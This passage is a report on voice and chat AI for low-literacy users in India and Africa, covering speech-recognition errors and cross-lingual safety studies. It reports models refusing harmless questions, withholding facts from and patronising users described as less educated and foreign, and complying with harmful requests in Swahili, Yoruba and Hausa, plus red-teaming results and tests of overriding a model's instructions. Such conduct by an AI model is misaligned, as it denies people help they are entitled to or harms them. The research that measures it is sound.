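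Real failures are not independent, because one cause can affect several stages. A question in Maithili is hard for speech recognition, and the model was probably trained on little Maithili text too. With the same three accuracies, 85% of users would succeed if the failures overlapped as much as possible, and 65% if they never coincided. Overlap raises the average success rate but concentrates the failures on the same people.

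Errors at one stage also affect the accuracy of later stages. A model that answers 90% of typed questions correctly will usually do worse with faulty transcripts. *SEA-HELM Audio* (2026) found that speaking test questions instead of typing them lowered scores by less than 11 percentage points for multiple-choice questions in Chinese and by more than 40 for following instructions in Tamil. The model can also correct a transcript error by guessing the right word from context.

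### FormBharo

In *FormBharo* (Hindi for "fill the form"), a phone service for new and expectant mothers in India, errors both spread and cancel out. Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026) built it at the Indian Institute of Science, and the charity ARMMAN is piloting it in rural Maharashtra to enrol low-income, Hindi-speaking mothers in a programme of care before and after birth. Health workers normally enrol women one at a time. With FormBharo, a mother answers questions over an ordinary phone call and has nothing to read, type or install.

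The system asks one question at a time. After speech recognition, a model picks out the answer, and fixed rules check it. For example, a phone number must have ten digits, and a birth date must be in the past. The rules also determine the next question, so the system asks a woman how many months pregnant she is only if she has said she is pregnant. A second model words the question, and a synthetic voice reads it at 90% of normal speed. After several invalid answers, the system skips the question or, for essential questions such as the district, ends the call.

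The published results come from a benchmark that the team built, not from the mothers' own calls. The researchers created five fictional mothers and had five women aged 18 to 35 record the characters' answers in Hindi. The women recorded each answer under four conditions: in good conditions, in noise, near or far from the microphone, and quickly or slowly. The 12-question form had 48 possible routes, so five characters and four recording conditions gave 960 simulated calls. Another 3,760 tests covered the two models' individual steps.

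Strict word error rate (WER) was almost useless for measuring how accurate the five speech recognition systems were. They had strict error rates of 83% to 101%, but only 6% to 13% after a model discounted differences that did not change the meaning or sound. Nova-3 had the lowest strict error rate but the second-highest adjusted one.

The remaining transcription errors still cause mistakes in later steps. The best models filled in every field correctly when given correct transcripts, but automatic transcripts lowered the typical model's accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on the speech recognition system. GLM-5.1's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 58.7% with Scribe v2, but only to 90.9% with Saaras v3. Most of the other models did best with Scribe v2, so testing the speech recognition systems and the models separately would not have revealed the problem.

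Even with perfect transcripts, Gemini 3 Flash handled only 96% of individual answers correctly. Its completed forms were still 100% correct, because all its mistakes were numbers in the wrong data format, which the rules converted. Rules of this kind cannot correct a misheard phone number that still has ten digits.

The team chose Scribe v2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for the first two steps, partly for speed and cost. Together they got 92.5% of fields right, which means about one in 13 was wrong. The system is instructed not to repeat the caller's answer back to her, which keeps calls short but removes her easiest chance to catch a mistake. Dalmia and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong entry could delay or deny care, and say that wider use will require ways to confirm or correct answers. Real callers will also hesitate, change their minds and give partial answers, which the scripted recordings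 don't include.

### Models that take audio directly

Some newer models accept a recording without a separate transcription stage. This can in principle preserve tone and emphasis and avoid errors from a bad transcript, but many of these models behave as if they transcribed the speech anyway. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared direct-audio models with chains that joined the transcription model Whisper to the same underlying language model. On one news-sorting task, when the direct model Ultravox and its matching chain both made a mistake, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time.

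Billa's chains also lost less accuracy in noise. With background voices as loud as the speaker, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10 points of accuracy on one task, while a chain lost less than three. Those questions were in English and used synthetic voices. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) reported the opposite result in Korean. The one direct model it tested beat a comparable chain at every noise level, with the largest gap in severe noise. The advantage evidently depends on the language and the systems, and neither study establishes which approach would work better in Telugu or Kinyarwanda.

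For African languages, the choice of model seems to matter more than the design. In *Afri-MCQA* (2026), openly available models answered almost none of the open-ended questions correctly when people asked them aloud in African languages, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well with speech as with text. Direct models can invent speech too. In *MECAT* (2025), one small model reported a voice saying "I'm gonna be a daddy" in a clip that contained no speech, although Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported none. One practical advantage of a chain is that it leaves a transcript for staff to check against the recording.

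### Hearing an answer instead of reading it

A correct answer can still fail in the last stage, when the user listens to it. A listener has to take the words in order, at the speaker's pace, and can't skim for the word "iron" or go back over the dose as a reader can. At 150 words a minute, a 300-word answer lasts two minutes, and to hear one sentence again, the listener has to find it in the recording or replay all of it. A web address is of little use when read aloud, and so is a phone number if the listener can't write it down.

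Listeners are most likely to miss warnings, because these tend to come at the end of an answer or appear only in print. A spoken reply should therefore begin with the danger signs, give one instruction at a time, and be easy to repeat. But anyone nearby can hear it, so it is poorly suited to private questions.

There is much less evidence on synthetic voices than on speech recognition. Dalmia and colleagues did not evaluate the voice that mothers hear, and the Delhi students could read a transcript on the screen as they listened.

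### Evidence that speech helps

Speech services reached people who cannot read long before large language models existed. Dalmia and colleagues point to Kilkari, an Indian service that phones women with recorded health messages. It has reached more than 10 million subscribers and made about 1.2 million calls a day. It only plays recordings, so it avoids speech recognition, but listeners cannot ask it questions.

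Early interactive services mostly had callers press keys. In 2009, Sherwani and colleagues found that people completed more tasks with a carefully designed speech system than with an equivalent touch-tone one, whether or not they could read well. In a 2010 field study of a voice forum for Indian farmers, Patel and colleagues found that users preferred keys to poor speech recognition. The findings are compatible because speech is easier when it works. Keys remain a sensible backup for answering yes or no or entering a phone number.

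*Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) compared ways of asking 315 married women in rural Uttar Pradesh and Bihar ten questions. Of these women, 38% had no formal schooling and 44% had only primary education. The questions moved from age and education to menstruation and contraception. On average, women answered 46% of them in a paper interview, 51% on a web form, 74% in an automated phone call and 89% with a conversational AI that used local forms of address, a suitable voice and small signs of listening, such as "hmm". Community health workers had helped choose the AI's voice and wording.

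Reading ability cannot explain the whole difference, because a volunteer read the questions aloud in the paper interview. Women may have been more willing to discuss contraception with a machine than with a local volunteer, much as GiveDirectly's recipients seemed to be. The comparison was not randomised, and each of the 21 volunteers used only one method, so a few persuasive or awkward volunteers could have shifted the results. Maurya measured how many questions the women answered, not whether the system understood what they said.

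## Unsafe and inconsistent answers in local languages

Developers did most of the model's safety training in English. Even if speech recognition transcribes the Telugu question about iron tablets correctly, the model may give dangerous advice, decline a harmless question, or misunderstand and write something irrelevant. It may also respond differently to the same question in Telugu and in Hindi.

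### Why English safety training may not carry over

One cause is a shortage of training text in these languages. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked at FineWeb2, a collection of more than 4 billion web documents that developers use to train models. Russian makes up 13% of it and French 7%, while all African languages together make up less than 0.5%. FineWeb2 leaves out English, so the African-language share of a model's full training data is probably even smaller.

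Models seem to perform better in languages with more web text. Azime and colleagues ranked 14 African languages by how much web text they have and by how well GPT-4o performed in them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation, where 1 is an exact match. Fourteen languages are too few for a firm conclusion. Newer models also lean towards English. OpenAI describes the training data of GPT-6 Astra, some of it from August 2026, as multilingual "with strong English coverage".

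Safety training examples are scarcer than ordinary text, and few exist in Hausa or Twi, so developers rely on transfer between languages. A model that has learned to handle a question about a dangerous home remedy in English should handle it in Hausa too, because the same network processes both languages.

Some harms never appear in English tests. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) drew on questions from African doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. One question was about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks. Translating an English test into a local language would not add that question, or one about whether Brahmins are superior to other castes.

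### The refusal signal inside models

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of transfer inside models. Before a model writes a reply, it converts the question into long lists of numbers. Harmful and harmless English questions produce numbers that differ in a consistent direction. Earlier research had linked this difference to refusals, so it serves as a refusal signal.

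The researchers measured the signal in English and then checked how much of it appeared when they gave the same models questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. A score of 100% means that harmful and harmless questions in one of these languages are as far apart in the English refusal direction as they are in English, and 0% means that they do not differ in that direction.

The results cover 12 model-language pairs across three models, Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5. In 11 pairs, the model kept less than 10% of the English signal, and in six of those the figure was slightly negative. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%. Having native speakers rewrite the translated questions in more natural local phrasing made little difference.

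A weak signal can mean that the model did not understand the question, or that it understood but did not connect it with refusing. Native speakers who read the replies found examples of both. AfriqueQwen, a model adapted for African languages, copied Twi questions back and inserted Bible verses. Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili.

These models are small by current standards, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The measurements are also only correlations, because nobody changed the signal to see whether the replies changed. The models broke Amharic words into so many fragments that the Amharic measurements may be unreliable.

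Researchers disagree about what causes these failures. Oppong and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, which found that the refusal signal is universal across languages in which models had received safety training. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that the failures come from how models act, not how they represent harm. If so, developers might be able to repair the link between representing harm and refusing without first collecting large amounts of new text.

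Harmful requests succeed more often in some languages than in others. In *LSR* (2026), a test with only 14 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of them in English but 35% to 55% in four West African languages. Most first-time users will never make such a request, but the training that teaches a model to refuse also shapes how it answers someone who asks about a double dose of a medicine or a violent husband.

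### IndicSafe: ten models in 12 Indian languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested whether models behave consistently across 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Telugu, Tamil, Odia and Urdu. Native speakers translated 500 English prompts into each language, for a total of 6,000. Of the English prompts, 330 concerned harms such as caste discrimination, religious hatred and health misinformation. Another 45 were deliberately ambiguous, and 125 were harmless, such as a question about the capital of Kerala.

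Ten models answered every prompt, producing 60,000 replies. GPT-4o then labelled each reply safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. The table shows the results for all ten models together and for six of them.

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 50.5% | 18.7% | 18.4% | 12.4% |
| Grok-3 | 83.7% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 | 78.7% | 5.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
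| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 2.6% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 58.5% | 20.7% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.9% | 45.5% | 35.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

The models differed widely from one another, which the average doesn't show. Two small, old models, Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 7B, produced half of all the unsafe replies. A charity that picks a free model of that size takes on far more risk than one that pays for a stronger model.

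The labels are also imprecise. The judge's instructions defined factually incorrect replies as unsafe, so Qwen's 49.5% includes ordinary mistakes as well as dangerous advice. They also defined an "appropriate refusal" as safe, although refusals had their own label, so two nearly identical refusals could get different labels.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri cut off every reply at 200 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), which may have made more replies ambiguous. Indian scripts often need more tokens per word than English, so a reply can end before it makes its main point. In one published example, the judge marked a Kannada reply about religious conversion as ambiguous because it was incomplete.

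The 125 harmless prompts matter most for ordinary users. Across all the models and languages, 4% to 9% of these prompts were refused, which researchers call over-refusal. Mistral 7B refused 77 of the 125 in Punjabi, and Llama 4, which did well overall, refused 29 (23%) in Telugu.

Models generally gave safe replies more often in Hindi and Marathi, and refused or gave ambiguous replies more often in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. In Odia, more than half of Qwen's replies were ambiguous.

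To check GPT-4o's judgments, 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 of the replies. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.64. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The annotators had a kappa of 0.67 with one another, so GPT-4o agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed among themselves. Agreement was highest in Hindi (0.69) and lowest in Nepali (0.57).

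In a separate check of 400 replies, the judge had marked 33 unsafe replies as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe, making the more dangerous mistake about twice as often.

### What 12.8% agreement means

The main result of IndicSafe is that agreement across languages was only 12.8%. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that identical prompts get different safety judgements in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes. This does not show that someone who switches from Hindi to Telugu will almost always get a different kind of answer.

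A prompt counts towards the 12.8% only if all 12 versions receive the same label. If each version independently got the prompt's usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would get it only about 12% of the time (0.84^12). A model could therefore be fairly consistent across languages and still produce a figure this low.

At the same 84% rate, two given languages would both get the usual label about 71% of the time, so a person who switched between them would see a different kind of answer in at most 29% of cases, not 90%. This calculation shows only how strict the measure is, because it assumes that replies are independent. In reality, some prompts are easy in every language and others are hard in all of them.

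The judge's mistakes lower the figure further. It misjudged 48 of the 400 replies (12%) in the separate check. If it made mistakes at that rate independently in each language, even a perfectly consistent model would appear consistent across all 12 languages only about 22% of the time.

The study's other measures give a better idea of the problem. Consistency across languages ranged from 58% for Mistral 7B to 85% for Grok-3. Of the prompts that the judge labelled harmful in English, it also labelled 63% harmful in most of the other languages. This is still a serious inconsistency, particularly for families who mix languages or share a phone between speakers of different languages.

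### When misunderstanding looks like safety

A model cannot help with a harmful request it does not understand. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, show how this can mislead a safety test. They wrote or adapted 400 openly harmful requests in English, 100 each on abusive language, dangerous instructions, political manipulation and ethnic or other stereotypes, and translated them into Yoruba, which about 42 million people speak, and Nigerian Pidgin, which mixes English with Nigerian languages.

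Six models answered all 1,200 requests. Two native speakers per language judged whether each reply was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood, and a third person settled disagreements. The results come from a sample of 2,160 replies, or 120 for each model in each language.

| Model | Harmful: English | Harmful: Yoruba | Harmful: Pidgin | Understood: English | Understood: Yoruba | Understood: Pidgin |
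|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 50% | 72% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 74% | 31% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 82% | 8% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 99% | 8% | 87% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 68% | 28% | 52% |

Anyanwu and colleagues define a cross-lingual safety gap as the share of harmful replies in a language minus the share in English:

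Gap = harmful share in the language − harmful share in English

A positive gap means the model is more dangerous in that language. For GPT-4o Mini in Yoruba, the gap is 23 percentage points (41% − 18%). The model refused 47% of requests in English but only 1% in Yoruba.

A negative gap often reflects a model's poor understanding of the requests rather than safer behavior. Qwen3 gave harmful replies to only 1% of the Yoruba requests, the lowest share in the table, and its gap is −12 points. But it refused just 1% of those requests and understood only 8%. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes repeated the Yoruba request word for word, and Aya 101 produced stock phrases unrelated to the subject. These failures would improve a model's score on a benchmark that counts only harmful replies.

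In Pidgin, which is closer to English, Qwen3 understood 87% of the requests, and 28% of its replies were harmful. This suggests that Qwen3 would give more harmful replies in Yoruba if it understood the language better. A model can avoid this problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood at least 92% of the requests in every language and gave harmful replies to no more than 13%.

A model can be trained on a language and still fail to understand most requests in it. Aya 101 understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests, although Yoruba was one of its 101 training languages. Anyanwu and colleagues suggest that each language got too small a share of the training.

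Some of the comprehension scores may be misleading. GPT-4o Mini scored 50% for comprehension in English, but it surely understands more than half of English requests. It also refused 47% of them, and the two figures add up to almost 100%, so the annotators may have counted many refusals as failures to understand. They evidently did not do this for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which refused 69% of English requests and scored 98% for comprehension. The apparent rise in GPT-4o Mini's comprehension from English to Yoruba is therefore probably an artefact of how its refusals were scored. The drop in comprehension for Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 8B is too large to explain this way.

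These requests were hostile, but models can misunderstand ordinary questions too. If a parent asks in Yoruba about a feverish child and the model repeats the question or answers a different one, a test for harmful content would probably not flag the reply, even though the parent still has no advice. If the reply is fluent, the parent may not realise that it answers the wrong question.

### Filters and readiness for testing

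A charity can add a filter, a separate program that checks questions or answers and blocks, changes or flags them. UbuntuGuard measures how well filters and general models do this in ten African languages. It does not test what a chatbot would say to a user.

Abdullahi and colleagues used questions that 155 experts in six African countries had written for an earlier project. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for a good answer. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them, and Google Translate put the rules and conversations into the African languages. The filter had to identify which conversations broke the rules.

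The researchers scored 15 systems with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of violations a system flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The best general model, DeepSeek-3.1, scored 98 in English and 81 when both the rules and the conversations were in an African language. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's model for checking content against written rules, fell from 97 to 78, and the larger version fell from 95 to 52. NeMoGuard, an English filter from NVIDIA, fell from 37 to 1.

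Keeping the rules in English and translating only the conversations gave better results for 11 of the 15 systems. This is useful for a charity, because its staff can write rules in English even if its users speak Hausa. It does not remove the gap, though. Llama 3.3 had the best score in this arrangement, 88, which was still more than ten points below its score in English.

When everything was translated, the systems misjudged an average of 24% of conversations in Swahili, 32% in Zulu and 44% in Nyanja, a language of Malawi. But only 39 Nyanja test items passed the quality check, so the Nyanja figure is rough. Machine translation may also have made some violations less clear. Native speakers checked 20 items in each of four languages, and the researchers applied the resulting quality threshold to all the others.

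Azime and colleagues asked which African languages safety researchers should test next. They compared the amount of web text, the quality of Gemini's translations, the number of speakers and whether a country where people speak the language has a national AI policy. They sorted the languages into four categories:

- **Fully ready (15 languages).** These include Swahili, Hausa, Amharic, Yoruba, Igbo, Kinyarwanda and Nigerian Pidgin.
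- **Mostly ready (10).** Examples are Twi, Xhosa, Tswana and Tumbuka.
- **Emerging (33).** Wolof, Ewe, Tigrinya, Lingala and Luganda are in this category.
- **Foundational support needed.** This covers every other African language, out of more than 2,000 on the continent.

A "ready" language is ready to be included in safety tests, which does not mean that AI is safe to use in that language. Yoruba is fully ready, yet two of the six models in the Yoruba study understood only 8% of what they read. Tumbuka is mostly ready, but Abdullahi and colleagues dropped it from UbuntuGuard because the machine translations scored close to zero. A national AI policy does not improve a model's understanding of the language, though it may help a country supervise AI.

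The readiness report also found that GPT-4o reliably answered Swahili prompts in Swahili, but often failed to answer Oromo, Tigrinya and Bambara prompts in the language of the prompt and tended to use English instead. Even an accurate and harmless English reply may be of no use to someone who speaks only Oromo.

### Is the gap closing?

Not every test finds a large gap. Government AI institutes from several countries, led by Singapore's, tested two models in ten languages, including Telugu and Swahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people judged the models' handling of harmful requests in every language to be within about 10% to 15% of the English results. The tests covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions, but not health advice.

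In Telugu and Kiswahili, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 sometimes opened with a warning and then gave some of the harmful instructions anyway. They also made things up or wrote gibberish more often in these languages and in Farsi. Both models were already old when the results appeared in January 2026.

Current models show a much smaller language gap on knowledge tests. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* compares how Claude models do on the same exam questions in different languages. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest, reaches 99.4% of its English score in Hindi, 99.2% in Bengali and Swahili, and 98.5% in Yoruba.

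The cheaper models score lower. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 96.6% in Hindi, 94.0% in Swahili and 87.0% in Yoruba. A charity that pays for every reply may well choose a model like Haiku, so its users would face the larger gap. All the models ran at their highest effort setting, which is slow and expensive for a chat service. The exam questions measure knowledge and don't test whether a model gives a frightened parent safe advice.

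Safety results for recent models are less detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied Claude Fable 5.1 in September, covers harmful and harmless requests in seven languages. Hindi is the only Indian language among them, and none are from sub-Saharan Africa.

In Anthropic's app, 99.5% of Fable 5.1's replies to harmful requests were harmless, and the model refused 0.3% of harmless requests. Without the app's standing instructions, the share of harmless replies fell to 94.7%, but the model refused no harmless requests. The second set of figures is more relevant to a charity that builds its own chatbot, because the charity has to write its own instructions. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra safeguards it applies in live services. It also graded strictly, and some of the replies it counted as failures discouraged drug use but described how to make an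 injection safer.

Anthropic combines the results for all seven languages, which can hide a weak one. If each language had the same number of prompts and all the failures were in Hindi, the Hindi failure rate would be about 3% in the app and 37% without the app's instructions. Nothing suggests that the failures cluster like this, but the combined figure cannot rule it out. The absence of refusals is more informative because it must also hold for Hindi. Over-refusal of clearly harmless questions in Hindi, which was common in some of the IndicSafe models, is evidently avoidable.

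OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. An overall improvement does not show whether Telugu or Hausa speakers benefit as much as English speakers.

The knowledge gap is therefore closing for Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, and is nearly gone in Anthropic's strongest model. The best recent evidence on safety covers Hindi. The safety evidence for Telugu, Swahili, Yoruba and Hausa comes from models that developers have since replaced, and there is hardly any for most African languages. Better understanding of a language should reduce the number of irrelevant replies, but Qwen3's results in Pidgin show that it can also expose weak safety training. A good exam score in Yoruba is therefore a reason to repeat the safety tests in that language.

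Tone can differ between languages even when the content is safe. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) summarises research that Anthropic published in July 2026 on how Claude's expressed values vary by language. In Hindi, Claude tends to be warm and reassuring, while in English it is more likely to challenge the user's assumptions. In Indonesian, it carries out the request without mentioning its own uncertainty. These differences could affect whether someone who keeps vomiting after taking a tablet decides to see a nurse, but labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" do not capture them.

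## Refusals when no other help is near

The simplest reply to the question about iron tablets is "please see a doctor". This is sound advice for a woman who lives near a clinic, can pay for the visit and can leave the house when she wants to, but it amounts to a refusal for a woman who cannot go. "Talk to a lawyer" and "call a helpline" also depend on her being able to get that help, and the lawyer may charge more than she earns or the helpline may have nobody who speaks Telugu.

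*Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025), a study in Latin America, describes what keeps people away from care. Money, including fares and wages lost by missing work, came up most often, followed by distance. Some people did not know that they had to queue, make an appointment or bring documents.

Women in Mumbai who tested a reproductive health chatbot were frustrated when it told them to consult a doctor and said little else. Deva, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *Kya family planning after marriage hoti hai?*, explain that the women were using the chatbot because they had nobody else to ask. The Myna Mahila Foundation, the charity that runs the chatbot, then added remote consultations so that women told to see a doctor could talk to one.

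### Four ways to reply

A model can combine four kinds of reply to the woman with the iron tablets.

- **Answer.** It explains that iron often upsets the stomach and that taking the tablet with food may help.
- **Answer in part.** It gives this general advice and lists the signs of something worse, but leaves the dose to a nurse.
- **Ask a question back.** It asks how often she vomits and whether she can keep water down.
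- **Refer.** It sends her to a clinic.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, includes criteria for choosing how to respond. If the description has too little detail to rule out an emergency, the model should ask for the missing facts. Failing that, it should give a conditional reply, for example that a rash can wait unless the person also has difficulty breathing. Advice on self-care should say when to get help.

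If a chatbot replies with a question, a user whose phone belongs to someone else or whose data is about to run out may not be able to answer. A conditional reply is useful even if she never writes again. The Mumbai women asked few follow-up questions, even when the chatbot encouraged them to. When it asked one woman about her periods, weight and thyroid, she replied that she had no information and only wanted to know the possible reasons for not getting pregnant. *Koyi Sawaal Nahi Hai* ("There are no questions", 2025), a study of maternal health chatbots, also describes silence around asking questions and irregular access to phones.

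### When the clinic is a day away

Suppose 100 pregnant women ask about vomiting after taking iron tablets (all numbers here are invented). For 90 of them the vomiting is an ordinary side effect, and the other 10 have an illness that needs treatment. A clinic visit solves either problem. An ill woman who does not reach a clinic suffers 20 points of harm, while a woman with the side effect who gets no help stops taking the tablets and suffers 2.

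If the model only refers the women to a clinic, 90% of both those with the side effect and those who are ill go to one nearby, but only 20% go to one a day's travel away. If it only gives advice, the advice helps 81 of the 90 women with the side effect, and all the ill women stay at home. If it also lists the danger signs and tells women who have them to go to a clinic, 80% of the ill women go to a nearby clinic and 50% to a distant one.

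| Reply | Total harm, clinic nearby | Total harm, clinic a day away |
|---|---|---|
| Referral only | 38 | 304 |
| Advice only | 218 | 218 |
| Advice, danger signs and referral | 58 | 118 |

Referral alone does the least harm when a clinic is nearby. When the clinic is a day away, it leaves eight ill women and 72 women with the side effect without help (8 × 20 + 72 × 2 = 304). It also sends 18 women on a long journey they did not need, and the table leaves out their fares and lost wages. Advice that includes danger signs does much less harm in this case (5 × 20 + 9 × 2 = 118).

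The result would hold even if the danger signs led only 20% of the ill women to travel, the same share as a referral alone. The total would then be 178, still well below 304.

Asking a question first could result in less harm, but only if most women reply. With no help at all, the 100 women would suffer 380 points of harm. Even with perfect care for every woman who replied, total harm would exceed the 118 points if more than 31% of the women did not reply.

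### When the model should still decline

The model should refuse some questions even when the clinic is far away. Suppose the women ask how many tablets to take, and a wrong dose does 20 points of harm. Once the model gets more than about 11% of doses wrong, its advice does more harm than only referring them to the clinic. It should then leave out the dose, but it can still give the danger signs.

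In an emergency such as heavy bleeding, advice on home remedies wastes time. The model should tell the person to leave for a hospital at once and whom to call for transport. Leaving quickly is even more urgent when the journey is long.

Models also give wrong advice often enough to justify caution. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examines 15,555 real health conversations that 754 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had with ChatGPT between December 2022 and February 2026. A Gemini model rated the safety of each reply and classified 21% to 26% of conversations as high-risk, depending on the country. The share was 8% to 12% for general health information, but 40% to 48% for questions about managing a condition.

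One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found incorrect or harmful advice in 61 and a missing referral in 56. In one case, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant exposed to the disease. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Si and colleagues with simulated patients, in which ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful medicines in 23 of 27 trials. Its diagnosis was correct in 16 of those.

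The high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. This doesn't prove that newer models give worse advice, because each conversation got the score of its worst reply, so longer conversations had more chances to fail. The participants were crowdworkers, who are used to being online, and no doctor checked the ratings. The scoring also rewarded safeguards such as referrals, whether or not the user could reach a doctor.

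Some harm came from ChatGPT not taking into account what users had revealed in earlier conversations, such as an ulcer or an operation. When the Gemini model was also given this history, it reclassified about a quarter of the apparently safe conversations as high-risk. On a shared phone, however, the history may be someone else's, such as a sister's or a mother-in-law's.

Operators also have a legal reason for caution. If a chatbot advises a wrong dose, a written record connects it to the injury, while the harm from a refusal is hard to trace to anyone. Liability therefore pushes operators towards refusing even when an answer would do less harm.

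### Users described as foreign or less educated

A refusal is also unfair if the model would have answered someone else. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested this with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small model Llama 3 8B. They gave each model 1,000 school science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, all multiple-choice and in English. Before each question they put either a short first-person description of the user or, for comparison, nothing.

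The descriptions varied in education, command of English and country. "Dr. Sharon Williams" was a Harvard-trained neuroscientist, while "Alexei" came from a small Russian village, had little schooling and wrote in broken English.

All three models gave fewer correct answers to the misconception questions when the description of the user suggested little education or non-native English. Drops on the science questions were smaller, with some large exceptions. In one comparison, Claude answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly without a description, 94.8% for an educated Iranian, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. Two other descriptions of less educated Iranians gave about 80%, so the wording evidently matters a lot. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in the first comparison, and Llama did better than usual on the misconception questions when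 the user was a less educated Iranian.

Claude refused 10.9% of questions when the user was described as less educated and foreign, compared with 3.6% when no description was given. Neither trait alone had this effect: the rate was 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama each refused less than 2% of questions from less educated foreign users. Claude withheld facts about nuclear power, weapons and female health from these users that it gave to others. When one of them asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude suggested talking about something closer to the user's interests, such as fishing.

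The researchers also found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 44% of the replies they examined from Claude to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users and for the other models. Claude may have misunderstood the prompt in some of these cases. Asked about investing, it wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". It was speaking as the villager, perhaps because the user's description and the question came as one text. A person with little schooling would still find such a reply insulting or useless.

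Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions are caricatures and that people rarely introduce themselves this way. A more realistic risk is an assistant that remembers personal details from earlier chats. The models are also old now, although MIT News' *Study* still called them "leading AI models" in 2026.

Later studies have tested parts of the finding. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 openly available models about 191,000 English writing requests of varying fluency. The least fluent requests got substantially worse replies than the most fluent. Spelling mistakes did not carry over into the answers, but weak vocabulary and organisation did. These results support the finding for non-native English without relying on invented biographies, though only for writing tasks.

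The evidence on refusals is more reassuring. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a Llama model refused no requests for harmless advice, whatever the user's stated identity. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that the choice of model affected needless refusals more than the description of the user did. Newer models mostly refused less, though Google's Gemma was an exception.

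*HealMed* (2026) counted outright refusals of medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 1.5% of questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. So general models have largely stopped refusing medical questions outright, unlike some of the older models in IndicSafe. But such a test might not count a reply that says only "see a doctor" as a refusal, and a charity's own rules can make a model refuse again.

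In *Beyond the Rubric*, S. Dey and colleagues (2025) gave Myna's chatbot 330 English questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice. The chatbot could not respond to 26% of them. Many of these were reasonable to decline, such as requests for medical billing codes or questions about other countries.

### What women ask, and in which words

Deva and colleagues analysed 2,118 questions that women from a poor, mostly migrant community in Mumbai put to Myna's chatbot between December 2023 and March 2024. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4 and used Hinglish, which is Hindi in Roman letters mixed with English. The women asked 657 questions about contraception and 541 about family planning. They sent nearly 1,900 of their questions between 6 a.m. and noon, perhaps because they had more privacy then. Myna paid the women to come up with questions, and one woman asked her sister and neighbours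 for ideas, so the counts are a poor guide to what women would ask unprompted.

Many questions went beyond medical facts. A newly married woman asked what to do about relatives who were pressing her to have children, and the chatbot explained methods of contraception but did not address how to deal with her relatives.

The chatbot also misunderstood indirect wording. It took the Hindi question "baccha kyu nahi rukta", which can mean "why can't I get pregnant?", to mean "why doesn't the baby stop crying?" A health worker also objected when the chatbot said that a contraceptive sponge "is put" into the vagina, and preferred the less explicit "use".

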